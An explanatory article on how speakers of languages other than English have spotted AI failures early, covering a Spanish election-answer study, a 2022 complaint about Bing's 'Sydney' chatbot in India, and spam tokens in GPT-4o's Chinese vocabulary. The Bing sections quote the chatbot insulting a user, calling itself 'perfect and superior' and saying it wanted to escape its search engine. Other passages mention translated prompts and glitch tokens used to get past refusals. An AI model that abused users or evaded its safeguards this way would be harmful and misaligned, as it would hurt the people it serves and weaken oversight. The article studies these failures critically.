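# Speakers of Languages Other Than English as Early Detectors of AI Model Failures

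## Why users of other languages may see a failure first

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write by predicting text in very large collections, and a single model usually answers in dozens of languages. Speakers of languages other than English have sometimes encountered a fault in these models, or in related systems such as machine translators, before the company that built the system said anything publicly about it. The cases below involve Microsoft's Bing chatbot in India, the Chinese vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o, refusals in less-resourced languages, Meta's translations, abusive replies from xAI's Grok, and crisis conversations in French and Russian.

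A *model failure* is any behaviour of an AI system that its developer did not intend or would not defend, from odd wording to serious harm. *Early detection* means that someone outside the company recorded a dated observation of such a failure before the developer publicly acknowledged it or before it became widely known.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of ChatGPT's active consumer users mainly use a language other than English, but gives no exact share. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic are the most common of these languages. Among languages with at least a million active users in June 2026, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had grown fastest in share since July 2023. The count covers adults on individual plans who had used the service in the previous week, and OpenAI assigns each person the language they used in the most messages. Someone who mixes Hindi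 and English therefore counts under only one of them. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English* points out that the data omit business and education accounts as well as Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so the balance in workplaces may be quite different.

The absolute numbers are large. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) puts ChatGPT's users at more than a billion. In November, OpenAI's India head, Prabhjeet Singh, said that India had more weekly users than any other country, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). Singh also said that the company was concentrating on Hindi and regional languages because most of India does not use English as its main language, according to Yang Liang's *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场* (2026).

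A *language community* is a group of people who use a system in the same language and share forums, media or networks where they compare what they see. Comparing answers matters as much as the number of users, because someone who sees a strange answer alone has little way of telling whether the model failed or the question was badly worded.

### Where English dominates

English has an advantage at nearly every stage of building a model, beginning with the training text. Many developers start from the archives of Common Crawl, an organisation that collects web pages in bulk. Google filtered these archives to make C4, the dataset it used to train its T5 models, and Hugging Face made its FineWeb dataset the same way. Common Crawl acknowledges that English is overrepresented, and in December 2024 it launched a project that invites speakers of other languages to help.

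Sources disagree about how overrepresented English is online. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites in mid-August 2026, with Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026), from a group that measures languages on the internet, found that only 22% of pages on the million most visited sites were in English. OBDILCI attributes the difference to older methods, which it says favour English because they handle multilingual sites badly. Neither figure is the share of English in any particular model's training set, since developers filter what they collect. The dispute makes little difference to *low-resource languages*, such as Yoruba, which have little digital text to train and test models on. English, Chinese and Spanish are high-resource languages.

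Before training begins, the developer chooses a *tokenizer*, which splits text into *tokens* (words or parts of words) from a fixed vocabulary. A poor text collection can affect this vocabulary too, as it did when spam ended up among GPT-4o's Chinese tokens.

The imbalance may affect more than the model's vocabulary. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) examined models' internal states while they produced text in other languages, and found evidence that they use English to determine the meaning of what they write next. It also found that the amount of vulgar vocabulary in those states varied by language, most noticeably where the developer had done no safety training in the language. These words do not necessarily appear in the answer, but the paper suggests that they could make a model easier to manipulate.

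Safety training is part of *post-training*, the stage after the first pass over large text collections, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If nearly all the examples of what to refuse are in English, the model has to apply what it learned from them to Hindi or Yoruba with few or no examples in those languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, found that English dominates research on safety benchmarks, safety training methods and attacks against models, while low-resource languages account for a small share. English dominated even though the review excluded studies that dealt with English alone. However, the review also included only papers written in English, so it would have missed safety work published in Chinese, for example.

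Published research is an imperfect guide to what companies do in private, and this matters most for *red teaming*, organised testing in which people try to make a system fail before or after release. Among other things, red teams look for *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. A red team can test only in languages its members speak or can translate into, and a translated attack tends to reflect the concerns of the people who first wrote it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) draws on a 2025 survey by Zheng Xin Yong and colleagues to argue similarly that safety standards built for English do not translate well to other settings.

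After release, developers rely on automatic filters, user complaints, and staff who review some of what these turn up. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which harmful prompts translated into underrepresented languages got past filters designed mainly for English. It also criticizes newer multilingual benchmarks for scoring safety only by whether the model refuses. A model can pass such a test in every language and still agree with a user's dangerous premise when the request isn't obviously forbidden.

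How companies handle complaints is much harder to see from outside. People send *incident reports* to developers, regulators or public databases when they believe an AI system has failed or caused harm. If a report arrives in Kannada, someone has to understand what it is about before anyone can judge how urgent it is. A *native reviewer*, a fluent speaker who reads the report and the AI's output in the original language, can do that. Staff working from a machine translation may miss the word the complaint is about.

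### A measured gap: election answers in Spanish

Far more text is available in Spanish than in Kannada or Yoruba, but chatbots still serve Spanish speakers worse than English speakers. The best current measurement comes from *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that works on extremism and online manipulation. In June 2026, ISD tested six chatbots on elections in ten US states. For each state, it wrote fifteen ordinary voter questions, on topics such as registration and postal voting, and five loaded questions based on false or misleading claims. It put each question to each chatbot once in English and once in Spanish, with web search on, and collected 2,400 answers.

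The researchers compiled a reference answer to each ordinary question from official sources. An AI model then flagged possible errors and omissions, and seven analysts judged the answers. They rated 71% of the English answers accurate and complete, against 55% of the Spanish ones. About 64% of that 16-point gap came from answers that got the main point right but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline or the option of a provisional ballot. Outdated or plainly wrong answers were also more common in Spanish, at 18% against 12% in English. Only 42% of the Spanish answers to "Can I vote by mail?" were complete, 35 points below the English figure.

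Every model did worse in Spanish than in English. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell the least, from 89% to 82%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 64% to 40%. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was the second most accurate model in English and still lost more than 20 points, so high accuracy in English does not guarantee a small language gap. This supports de la Fuente and colleagues' advice that developers treat the gap as a separate priority rather than expect general improvement to close it.

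The gap nearly vanished on the loaded questions, where the models refuted the misleading claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. The researchers attribute these high rates to the extensive press coverage and fact-checking of well-known election claims, and doubt the models would do as well on newer or more local rumours. One in six Spanish answers still had no linked source, against roughly 3% of English ones, and fewer Spanish answers sent the reader to an official source.

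The figures for single models are less certain. Each model answered 150 ordinary questions per language, so GPT-5.5's seven-point gap amounts to 134 good answers against 123, and because the researchers ran each prompt only once, a second run might have changed it. They also tested five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards present in the consumer apps, and they chose states where election law had recently changed or was in dispute. The overall gap is more reliable because it is based on 900 answers in each language, all six models showed a gap in the same direction, and analysts rechecked over 300 responses, from the questions where the English and Spanish scores differed most, to check that they had judged both languages alike.

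None of this makes Spanish-speaking voters early detectors, because a voter who gets an otherwise correct answer with one deadline missing sees nothing wrong with it. The ISD researchers could spot the omission because they had the reference text and the English reply to compare it with. A language community can suffer a failure for months without anyone in it noticing, and the failures it does notice will tend to be conspicuous ones, such as insults, threats or grotesque mistranslations.

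### Three ways of being early

Users of other languages can be the first to report a failure because they happen to run into it first, even though it exists in every language. If every user were equally likely to trigger a fault and to report it, the chance that the first report came from a user of another language would equal those users' share of the total, which is over half for consumer ChatGPT. The actual chance could be higher or lower. English-language testing removes some faults before the public meets them in English, and a company may launch a product in one country before others. But a complaint in English is much more likely to reach someone who can act on it. For a case to fit this explanation, the same failure should turn up later among English speakers. The language itself may then have contributed little, and the useful lesson for developers is to read complaints from everywhere.

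Only speakers of the language can recognise some other failures, so more testing in English would not remove their advantage. A tester who knows no Hindi cannot tell that a Hindi reply is obscene, and one who knows Hindi but has never lived in India may miss an insult about caste. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) wrote prompts on caste, religion, gender, health and politics for this sort of reason, since tests designed elsewhere would leave out much of this material.

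The remaining possibility is that a safeguard works in English but fails in another language, and the standard example is weaker refusals in low-resource languages. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri tested ten models in twelve South Asian languages, which together have more than 1.2 billion speakers, and found that safety judgments on the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. If agreement means the same verdict in all twelve languages, one different verdict is enough to break it, and any two languages might still agree quite often. The figure also doesn't show whether a model refused something harmless in one language or allowed something harmful in another. Still, a developer could find many of these failures by running its existing tests in translation. When outsiders find them first, the most likely explanation is that nobody inside the company had looked, or that somebody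 had looked and the company had not acted.

These three explanations can overlap. An abusive reply in Turkish might come from a fault common to all languages, get past a filter that works better in English, and be fully understood only by people who read Turkish.

### Four questions for each case

A dated post, complaint or article can support a claim that a group of users noticed a failure first. Someone's later recollection of noticing it is not enough on its own, and a screenshot that surfaces after the news has broken is not much better evidence.

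The country a complaint comes from doesn't reliably show which language the user was using. If a user in Delhi complains in English about a conversation in English, that is evidence that the developer was paying too little attention to India, but not evidence about how the model performs in Hindi.

Early detection, as defined above, depends on what the developer had publicly acknowledged. Its staff may have known about the failure for months, in which case the outside report gave them no new information, though it may have added pressure.

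A fix that follows a complaint may have had another cause, such as an update the company had already scheduled. The strongest evidence that the complaint led to the fix is a statement from the developer connecting the two.

All of this applies only to recorded cases, which are a selected sample. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, covers a study by the group Ekō. The study found that four major chatbots had given false or misleading information and recommended candidates before Brazil's 2026 elections. The OECD's stated reasons for listing it refer to what a news article described, so the findings reached the monitor because they had reached the press. The same observation in a family's Yoruba group chat would probably have reached neither. Selection also favours good stories, and an outsider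 who was right before a large company makes a better story than one who raised a false alarm. To work out how often other language communities notice failures first, researchers would need to count those false alarms and the failures that English speakers reported first.

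## Complaints from India about Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2022

Microsoft began testing a chat feature for its Bing search engine, codenamed Sydney, in India in late 2020, more than two years before most people heard of it. MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot “for years”* (2023), citing The Verge, dates the first public tests within Bing to 2021, in a small number of countries.

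On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India named Deepa Gupta started a thread on Microsoft's support forum titled "this AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving". Gupta wrote that the chatbot "became rude" after a comparison with a robot called Sofia, and posted its replies. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) quotes several of them. When Gupta threatened to report the chatbot, it answered that no one would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed. You are wasting your time and energy." When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it called the user "either delusional or paranoid". Asked how to give feedback, it replied, "I am perfect and superior", according to *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose*, a Bloomberg story carried by the Malaysian newspaper The Star. Some of the exchange made no sense, such as the chatbot's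 claim that its creator was away on a secret mission to stop "Sophia", an enemy of some kind.

Other people joined in. According to Matsakis (2023) in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*, published by the news site Semafor, one wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered Gupta, unsure what the post meant, asked, "Is this regarding a Bing issue?"

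The date of the complaint is well supported. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat's unhinged responses months ago* reported in February 2023 that the thread's history showed no edits to the question or the replies since they were posted. The chatbot's words are less certain, because Gupta posted them and Mollman could not confirm them independently. But to invent the transcript in November, someone would have had to know or guess a codename that few outsiders knew, and also anticipate a style of abuse that became famous in February. The codename had already appeared on the same forum in 2021, when someone discussed a Bing chatbot called Sydney, according to a reader commenting on a post by Marcus, a scientist and prominent AI sceptic.

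### The launch and the rediscovery

Microsoft opened a preview of the new Bing to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023, 76 days after Gupta's post. Within about a week, people were publishing conversations in which it argued with, insulted or threatened them. The best-known account, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), appeared in the New York Times on 16 February. The chatbot told Roose that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the confines of a search engine, that it loved him and that he was unhappily married.

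Around 17 February, Microsoft limited the chatbot to five messages per conversation and 50 per day, and added filters that cut it off when users drew it into talking about its opinions or feelings. Simon Willison, a software developer, recorded these changes in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* (2023) and noted that the daily limit had risen to 100 by 24 February. Associated Press' *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes* (2023) reported on 22 February that Microsoft was bringing the chatbot to smartphones, less than a week after the fixes.

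On 19 February Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of advertising and web services, wrote on Twitter that Sydney had run in several markets for a year "with no one complaining" and that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". The next day Ben Schmidt, who worked at the data-mapping company Nomic, posted a link to Gupta's thread on Mastodon. Schmidt thought that Microsoft had tried the chatbot in India and Indonesia before the American launch, and that users there had run into some of the same problems. Marcus, who first suspected a hoax, wrote about the thread on 21 February, and the technology press covered it that week.

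Microsoft has since taken the forum down. Willison noted in a July 2025 update to *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (2023) that an archived copy of the thread remains. Readers can still see what Gupta wrote, but they must rely on Digital Trends' check of its editing history.

Gupta's post meets the definition of early detection because it recorded the failure twelve weeks before Roose's column, but it had no visible effect on when the public found out. Schmidt drew attention to it only after the same behaviour had made the front page.

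### How closely the complaint matched

Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* slightly overstates the similarity when it says that everything in the thread is exactly what happened in February, because the replies quoted from Gupta's exchange contain no declaration of love. In both periods, the chatbot became hostile to users who challenged it and used oddly rigid language, repeating the same sentence pattern ("You are either foolish or hopeless"). Digital Trends recognised those sentence forms from the February conversations. It also found other users in the thread reproducing the smiling emoji that the new Bing put after most of its answers.

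Windows Central points out that Gupta swore at the chatbot and threatened to expose it as the argument wore on. This provocation turned out to be part of the fault, though an engineer might have dismissed the complaint because of it. A chatbot of this kind receives the whole conversation so far as one text and predicts how it continues, so the most likely continuation of a quarrel is more quarrelling. Parakhin told Willison that the team had at first missed what happens when someone writes very rude or strange things for many turns. The model mixes up who said what and starts predicting the user's next message instead of replying.

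On 21 February, Jordi Ribas, who ran search and AI at Microsoft, similarly blamed very long sessions for answers "in a tone that we did not intend". If that was the cause, a limit of five messages makes sense, because the conversation resets before much hostility can build up.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that problems like these "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He may well have been right, but Microsoft had also tried the chatbot with members of the public in India. A company should expect to find problems in a public trial that it misses in the lab, and by Gupta's account this problem had appeared in India.

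### What Microsoft said about the tests

After the complaints resurfaced, Microsoft spokesperson Caitlin Roulston said that Sydney was an old codename for a feature based on earlier models, that testing had begun in India in late 2020, and that what the company learned had helped to inform the new Bing. Microsoft told Digital Trends that testing had started "more than a year ago". It told Matsakis that earlier lessons had also shaped its principles for responsible AI, which it was applying across engineering, research and policy. Brad Smith, the company's president, had already written that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the possible harms together and built special tools to measure them. When Mollman asked about Gupta's exchange, Microsoft did not comment on it and pointed to Ribas's post.

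Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had spent months tuning its Bing models to fix aggressive or disturbing replies, the earliest of which appeared on the company's own forum in November. So the behaviour may have become much rarer between November and February without disappearing. The February preview also had a far larger audience, with testers in more than 169 countries. If hostile conversations had become a tenth as common while the total number of conversations grew a hundredfold, users would still have had ten times as many hostile ones. Microsoft has not published the figures that would show whether anything like this happened.

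Parakhin's claim of "literally zero negative feedback" is hard to reconcile with months of tuning against hostile replies. The engineers may have been working from their own tests without ever seeing the forum, or one team may have known about the problem when Parakhin did not. Parakhin later conceded that the team had apparently missed some cases in its analysis, but that concession concerns the complaints and does not establish what the engineers had found themselves. Microsoft's public account also changed. In the first days after the hostile conversations, it described "social entertainment" as a new use for chat, and Matsakis notes that it did not initially reveal that it had tested the chatbot in India.

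### Which model was running in India

How much Microsoft could have learned about the February product from Gupta's thread depends partly on whether that product used the same model as Sydney in India. The new Bing ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Roulston's phrase "earlier models" implies that Sydney in India ran on a different model.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, disputed this in a June 2024 New York Times article that the NZ Herald also ran. Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. Kokotajlo had also heard that Microsoft ran the tests without approval from the deployment safety board, through which Microsoft and OpenAI were supposed to jointly review new models before release. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson,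 denied this, saying that the Indian tests used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after a predecessor of the board had approved it.

A book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey supports Kokotajlo's account. According to Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster* (2025), Hagey writes that Microsoft ran an unapproved test of GPT-4 in India and that OpenAI's independent directors learned of it informally. The book is limited corroboration because Hagey relied on insiders' accounts, as *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* explains, and some of those insiders may also have been Kokotajlo's sources. Microsoft has written that it and OpenAI set up the board's review process in 2021 and put GPT-4 through it. Both versions are consistent with this, since a formal review could have followed an unreviewed trial.

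Microsoft could also have changed the model partway through two years of testing, and nothing in Gupta's thread identifies the one that was answering on 23 November. If it was GPT-4, Gupta was using an early build of the product that Microsoft launched 76 days later, and the complaint was an early sign of the problems that made headlines in February. If Shaw is right, two different models produced the same kind of abuse with the same mannerisms. That would suggest a cause outside the model, perhaps in the instructions Microsoft gave both versions or in the way both handled long conversations. The mannerisms make the GPT-4 account somewhat easier to believe, but they are weak evidence against a flat denial.

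The February version used a different model, but Microsoft could still have tested it for the behavior described in the complaint. In an afternoon, someone on the team could have argued with it for twenty or thirty turns, threatened to report it, and read its replies to see whether the old fault remained.

Microsoft also had broader reasons to expect trouble. In 2016 it had withdrawn Tay, a Twitter chatbot, within a day because it was posting racist and sexist messages. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Matsakis is willing to forgive executives for overlooking a few forum posts, but argues that they should have known chatbots tend to go wrong when users provoke them. Gupta's transcript came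 much closer than these general warnings to showing what would set this chatbot off.

### A complaint in English

Gupta had no trouble reaching Microsoft. The complaint went to the company's own forum, and an employee or contractor answered it. What happened next is unclear. Willison's hunch is that the thread was so incomprehensible that nobody passed it up the chain. The representative's reply fits that guess, and someone who did not know the codename might not even have recognised "Sidney" as a Microsoft product. (Support desks lose complaints for many ordinary reasons.)

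Kokotajlo's account suggests a different failure, in which the safety board learned of the Indian tests through a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. If those reports came from India in 2022, the warnings did reach people with some power to act. But the article does not date them, and they could equally be the reports that filled the newspapers in February 2023.

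Language explains very little of this, since Gupta's conversation and complaint were both in English. Users in India ran into the fault early because Microsoft gave them the product early, and Americans saw much the same behaviour once they had it. Microsoft ran a public trial far from its headquarters and then, by Parakhin's account, overlooked some of what its users told it.

Being written in English probably helped the thread resurface, because Schmidt, Willison and Marcus could all read it and see at once that it matched what Roose had described. According to Schmidt, Microsoft had also tested the chatbot in Indonesia, but no complaint in Indonesian became part of the story. There may have been none, or there may have been some that nobody looking could read.

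## Spam and pornography in GPT-4o's Chinese vocabulary

When OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, it also published a file listing the model's vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. Many of the longer Chinese tokens were advertisements for pornography and online gambling. It took a reader of Chinese to notice this, whereas anyone who read English could recognise the abuse in Gupta's transcript.

### How a slogan becomes a token

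OpenAI builds its vocabularies by *byte-pair encoding*, a method from data compression. A program starts with single bytes, the smallest units of stored text (a Chinese character usually takes three). It counts how often each pair of neighbouring units occurs in a large sample of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new unit, called a token, adds it to the vocabulary, and counts again. It stops when the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose. Each new token gets the next number, so a low number means the token was common enough to be joined early.

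The program first cuts the sample into chunks and never joins units across a cut. It cuts English at spaces, so most English tokens are no longer than a word. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a chunk can be a whole phrase.

Suppose that a small sample contains the slogan 天天中彩票 ("win the lottery every day") 1,000 times, because spammers have pasted it across many pages. Ordinary writing in the sample has 天天 ("every day") another 300 times, 彩票 ("lottery") another 100 times, and the polite greeting 您好 ("hello") 400 times. Starting from whole characters to keep things short, the program makes these joins:

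| Step | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 天 + 天 | 1,300 | 天天 |
| 2 | 彩 + 票 | 1,100 | 彩票 |
| 3 | 天天 + 中 | 1,000 | 天天中 |
| 4 | 天天中 + 彩票 | 1,000 | 天天中彩票 |
| 5 | 您 + 好 | 400 | 您好 |

(At step 3 another pair, 中 + 彩票, is equally frequent, but the slogan becomes one token whichever pair is merged first.) A vocabulary with room for only four new tokens would include the slogan but not "hello". The counts are the same whether a thousand people wrote the phrase or one spammer pasted it a thousand times.

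Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) show in *Problematic Tokens* that GPT-4o's vocabulary contains this slogan and a longer version that begins "WeChat official account". They suggest that the open web gives a distorted sample of Chinese because large companies in mainland China hold most of the valuable text and block outside crawlers, while gambling and pornography sites hosted elsewhere are easy to collect.

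Spam also gets into respectable pages. *Speculating LLMs’ Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a page from a Chinese news site in mC4, a public collection of web text. The article was normal, but the name of a gambling game appeared 67 times on the page, mostly at the top and bottom. That name is also a GPT-4o token.

### The list of the 100 longest tokens

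MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o’s Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024) reports that on 14 May, Tianle Cai, a Princeton PhD student, extracted the 100 longest Chinese tokens from OpenAI's vocabulary file for GPT-4o. Only three were expressions people might use in everyday conversation. The rest were related to gambling or pornography, and the longest meant roughly "free Japanese porn video to watch". Cai called this "sort of ridiculous" and posted the list on GitHub.

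Cai may have noticed even sooner, since the GitHub script *Longest Chinese tokens in gpt4o* (ctlllll, 2024), posted under Cai's account name, is timestamped 19:53 on 13 May. *GPT-4o Release* (Yao, 2024), a blog post of 14 May, also mentions a Reddit post from release day that called the Chinese tokens contaminated. Cai may not have been the only person to notice, but all the accounts put the discovery within about a day of the release.

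The check took very little work. Cai's script loads the vocabulary, turns each token back into text, records its length and uses an off-the-shelf program to detect languages. In September 2023, suchenzang (2023) had already posted the longer tokens of Baichuan, a Chinese model, and they included "wear mask", "nucleic acid amplification testing" and "General Secretary Xi Jinping".

OpenAI's previous vocabulary, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used, did not have this problem. Zhengyang Geng, a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, told MIT Technology Review that its longest Chinese tokens were ordinary terms such as "life cycles". Cai thought the English tokens in the new vocabulary looked fine too, and suspected that OpenAI had not properly cleaned the Chinese text. Deedy Das, an investor who had worked on Google Search, agreed, and found no such spam among the longest Hindi and Bengali tokens.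 One user reported similar spam among the Korean tokens, but a commenter on Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* (2024) found mostly verb endings and English words spelled in Korean letters.

OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions before the article appeared. The article is the only report attached to the AI Incident Database's entry, *GPT-4o's Chinese Tokens Reportedly Compromised by Spam and Pornography*. Cai's list counts as early detection, though it is unknown whether anyone at OpenAI had already read through the Chinese tokens.

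### Undertrained tokens

A model receives each token as a number, not as the characters inside it. It uses the number to look up an *embedding*, a list of values that represents the token in all later calculations. These values start out random and become useful only if the token appears often enough in training. If a developer builds the vocabulary from unfiltered text and then removes the spam before training the model, the spam phrases stay in the vocabulary but rarely appear in the training data.

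Researchers call such tokens *undertrained*, or *glitch tokens* when they cause strange behaviour. Sander Land, an engineer at the AI company Cohere who has studied them, told MIT Technology Review that a model receives "kind of a random signal" when it encounters one. The best-known example before GPT-4o was SolidGoldMagikarp, a Reddit username that made ChatGPT produce unrelated and sometimes unsafe text. Some users used the Chinese tokens to get past GPT-4o's refusals.

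Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o in August 2024 on 166 Chinese tokens from the new vocabulary, each two to eleven characters long. They asked each model to write a sentence containing a given token. GPT-4 included the token in 81% of its sentences and GPT-4o in 45%. When asked to use the long WeChat lottery slogan, GPT-4o instead wrote about learning new vocabulary to express oneself better. When the researchers first split the tokens into shorter words, GPT-4o's score rose to 84% and GPT-4's to 91%. GPT-4's smaller gain suggests that using several short words is easier than reproducing one long string, but that can't account for most of GPT-4o's improvement.

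Zhang and colleagues later found the same weakness in newer models. They asked each model to explain or repeat ordinary and polluted Chinese tokens, and used the model DeepSeek-V3 to judge the explanations. GPT-4o explained 88% of the ordinary tokens correctly but only 44% of the polluted ones. GPT-4.1, released about a year later, explained 90% of the ordinary tokens and 46% of the polluted ones correctly. Repeating a token requires no knowledge of gambling slang, yet GPT-4.1 correctly repeated 97% of the ordinary tokens and 52% of the polluted ones.

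The older GPT-4 Turbo, whose vocabulary splits these phrases into smaller pieces, repeated all of them perfectly. Its explanations did get worse, falling from 86% to 72%, so part of GPT-4o's trouble with meaning may be that the phrases are obscure, but obscurity can't explain its failure to copy them.

### Which vocabularies contain polluted tokens

To count the bad tokens, Zhang and colleagues defined a Chinese token as *polluted* if it encodes content that is undesirable, uncommon or useless by the standards of mainstream Chinese. Undesirable content includes pornography and gambling. Uncommon phrases, such as "big banana", are unlikely to appear in standard Chinese, and useless ones, such as "leave something for the master", carry little meaning. The definition covers more than spam, and what counts as "mainstream" is partly a matter of judgement.

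Twelve native speakers, six of them with doctorates, labelled GPT-4o's tokens with the help of Google searches. The researchers then trained GLM-4-32B, a Chinese language model, on 3,920 labelled examples to serve as a detector for other vocabularies. The detector received each token with its top ten Google results. Search results matter because many of these phrases look innocent. For example, one token means "green grass" but is also the name of a pornographic app.

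The study covered nine vocabularies, which 23 models share between them. These are its counts for tokens of at least three Chinese characters:

| Models using the vocabulary | Polluted tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o1, o3, o4-mini | 773 | 46.6% |
| BLOOM | 118 | 1.68% |
| Qwen2, 2.5 and 3 | 48 | 1.00% |
| GLM4 | 19 | 0.25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 17 | 0.17% |
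| MiniCPM | 6 | 5.77% |
| Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2 | 6 | 5.77% |
| Gemma 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.08% |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 0% |

The paper's abstract says that more than 23% of GPT's Chinese tokens with over two characters concern pornography or gambling, but the figure in the paper's own table is 40.9%. The 23% seems to come from the labelled set of 3,920 tokens, which includes two-character tokens. In that set, 23.3% are polluted in some way and 20.4% concern pornography or gambling.

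People labelled the GPT-4o tokens, while the detector labelled the tokens in the other vocabularies. This difference would be a problem if the gap between GPT-4o and the others were small. If anything, the detector seems to flag too many tokens. Those it flagged in other vocabularies include "sexual disease", "sports lottery" and iQiYi, the name of a popular legal video site. Removing such entries would widen the gap.

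### Estimating the training data from token numbers

OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o's training data, so Zhang and colleagues tried to infer how much spam it contained from the order of the tokens. Their starting point is Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so that the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the first. Since byte-pair encoding numbers tokens in roughly descending order of frequency, a token's number should say something about how common it was. The researchers trained tokenizers on four open text collections and fitted a curve of the form

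*F*(*i*) = *e*<sup>*a*</sup> × *i*<sup>*b*</sup>

where *i* is the token's number, *F* its estimated frequency, and *a* and *b* are constants, with *b* negative. Real tokens scatter widely around such a curve, so they fitted one for the middle of the cloud and two for its upper and lower edges.

The researchers checked the method on mC4, where they could count the spam directly. It estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, when the true figure was 2.14%. Although the estimate was nearly half again too high, the method is accurate enough to distinguish a lightly polluted dataset from a heavily polluted one. It was less accurate at dividing the spam into categories.

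For GPT-4o they chose the name of a Japanese pornographic actress, token number 185,946. They read the name's share of the text from the curve, measured how much of a typical web page about the actress the name takes up, and concluded that such pages made up about 0.5% of the data. When they mixed such pages into an open collection at that rate and trained a new tokenizer, the name became token 181,497, close to its place in GPT-4o's vocabulary. Higher and lower rates fitted less well. But the paper is inconsistent about whether the 0.5% refers to all of the training data or only to the Chinese part, which would be a far smaller amount.

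The study's most striking comparison, that the actress's name appeared about 2.6 times as often as 您好 (the polite "hello"), is weaker than it looks. The greeting is token 188,633, only 1.4% further down the list, and neighbours on a curve like this one have almost equal frequencies. The formula the researchers cite for the comparison also weights each token by its length, and the name has five characters to the greeting's two, which alone gives a factor of 2.5. The two expressions were probably about equally common in the data, which is still odd for an actress's name and an everyday greeting.

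### Whether the model itself learned from spam

All of these estimates assume that OpenAI trained the model on the same kind of text it used to build the vocabulary. In the comments on Language Log, Dominik Lukes objected that these are separate datasets. If the spam was only in the vocabulary data, the polluted tokens would waste some computing power but have little other effect on the model. Another commenter pointed out that spammers often repeat long phrases, so a list of the longest tokens overstates spam's share of the text. The post had made this mistake, taking Cai's list to mean that such phrases accounted for 90% of the language used to train the model.

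The second objection is clearly right. In a later audit of Chinese web text, *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) counted only tokens of three or more characters and put mC4's pollution at 25%. The earlier study counted all Chinese tokens and put it at about 2%. The two studies used different samples and methods, but much of the gap probably comes from leaving out the short tokens that make up most ordinary Chinese.

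GPT-4o's failures are some evidence that OpenAI used separate datasets and filtered the spam out at a later stage, since a model that had read thousands of these advertisements should at least be able to repeat them. Zhang and colleagues instead suggest that the phrases were in the initial training text but absent from post-training. They note that GPT models given one polluted token tend to answer with others, as if they had learned that the phrases go together.

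The best evidence on this comes from *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025). Finke took 50 Chinese tokens with unusually large embeddings and asked GPT-5 and OpenAI's open models, four times each, to translate them and name the language. A model can translate a token only if its training connected that token with its meaning. The models recognised some of the spam tokens, including one that means "watch explicit videos for free", but failed on many others. Anthropic's Claude 4 got them all right, so the questions were not too hard.

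GPT-5's training data therefore probably included some of these phrases, though we can't tell from this how many or where they came from. Recognised tokens tended to have more search hits on GitHub, where some pages are spam and others are lists of phrases for moderators to block. GPT-5 may have learned a few of the pornographic phrases from those lists.

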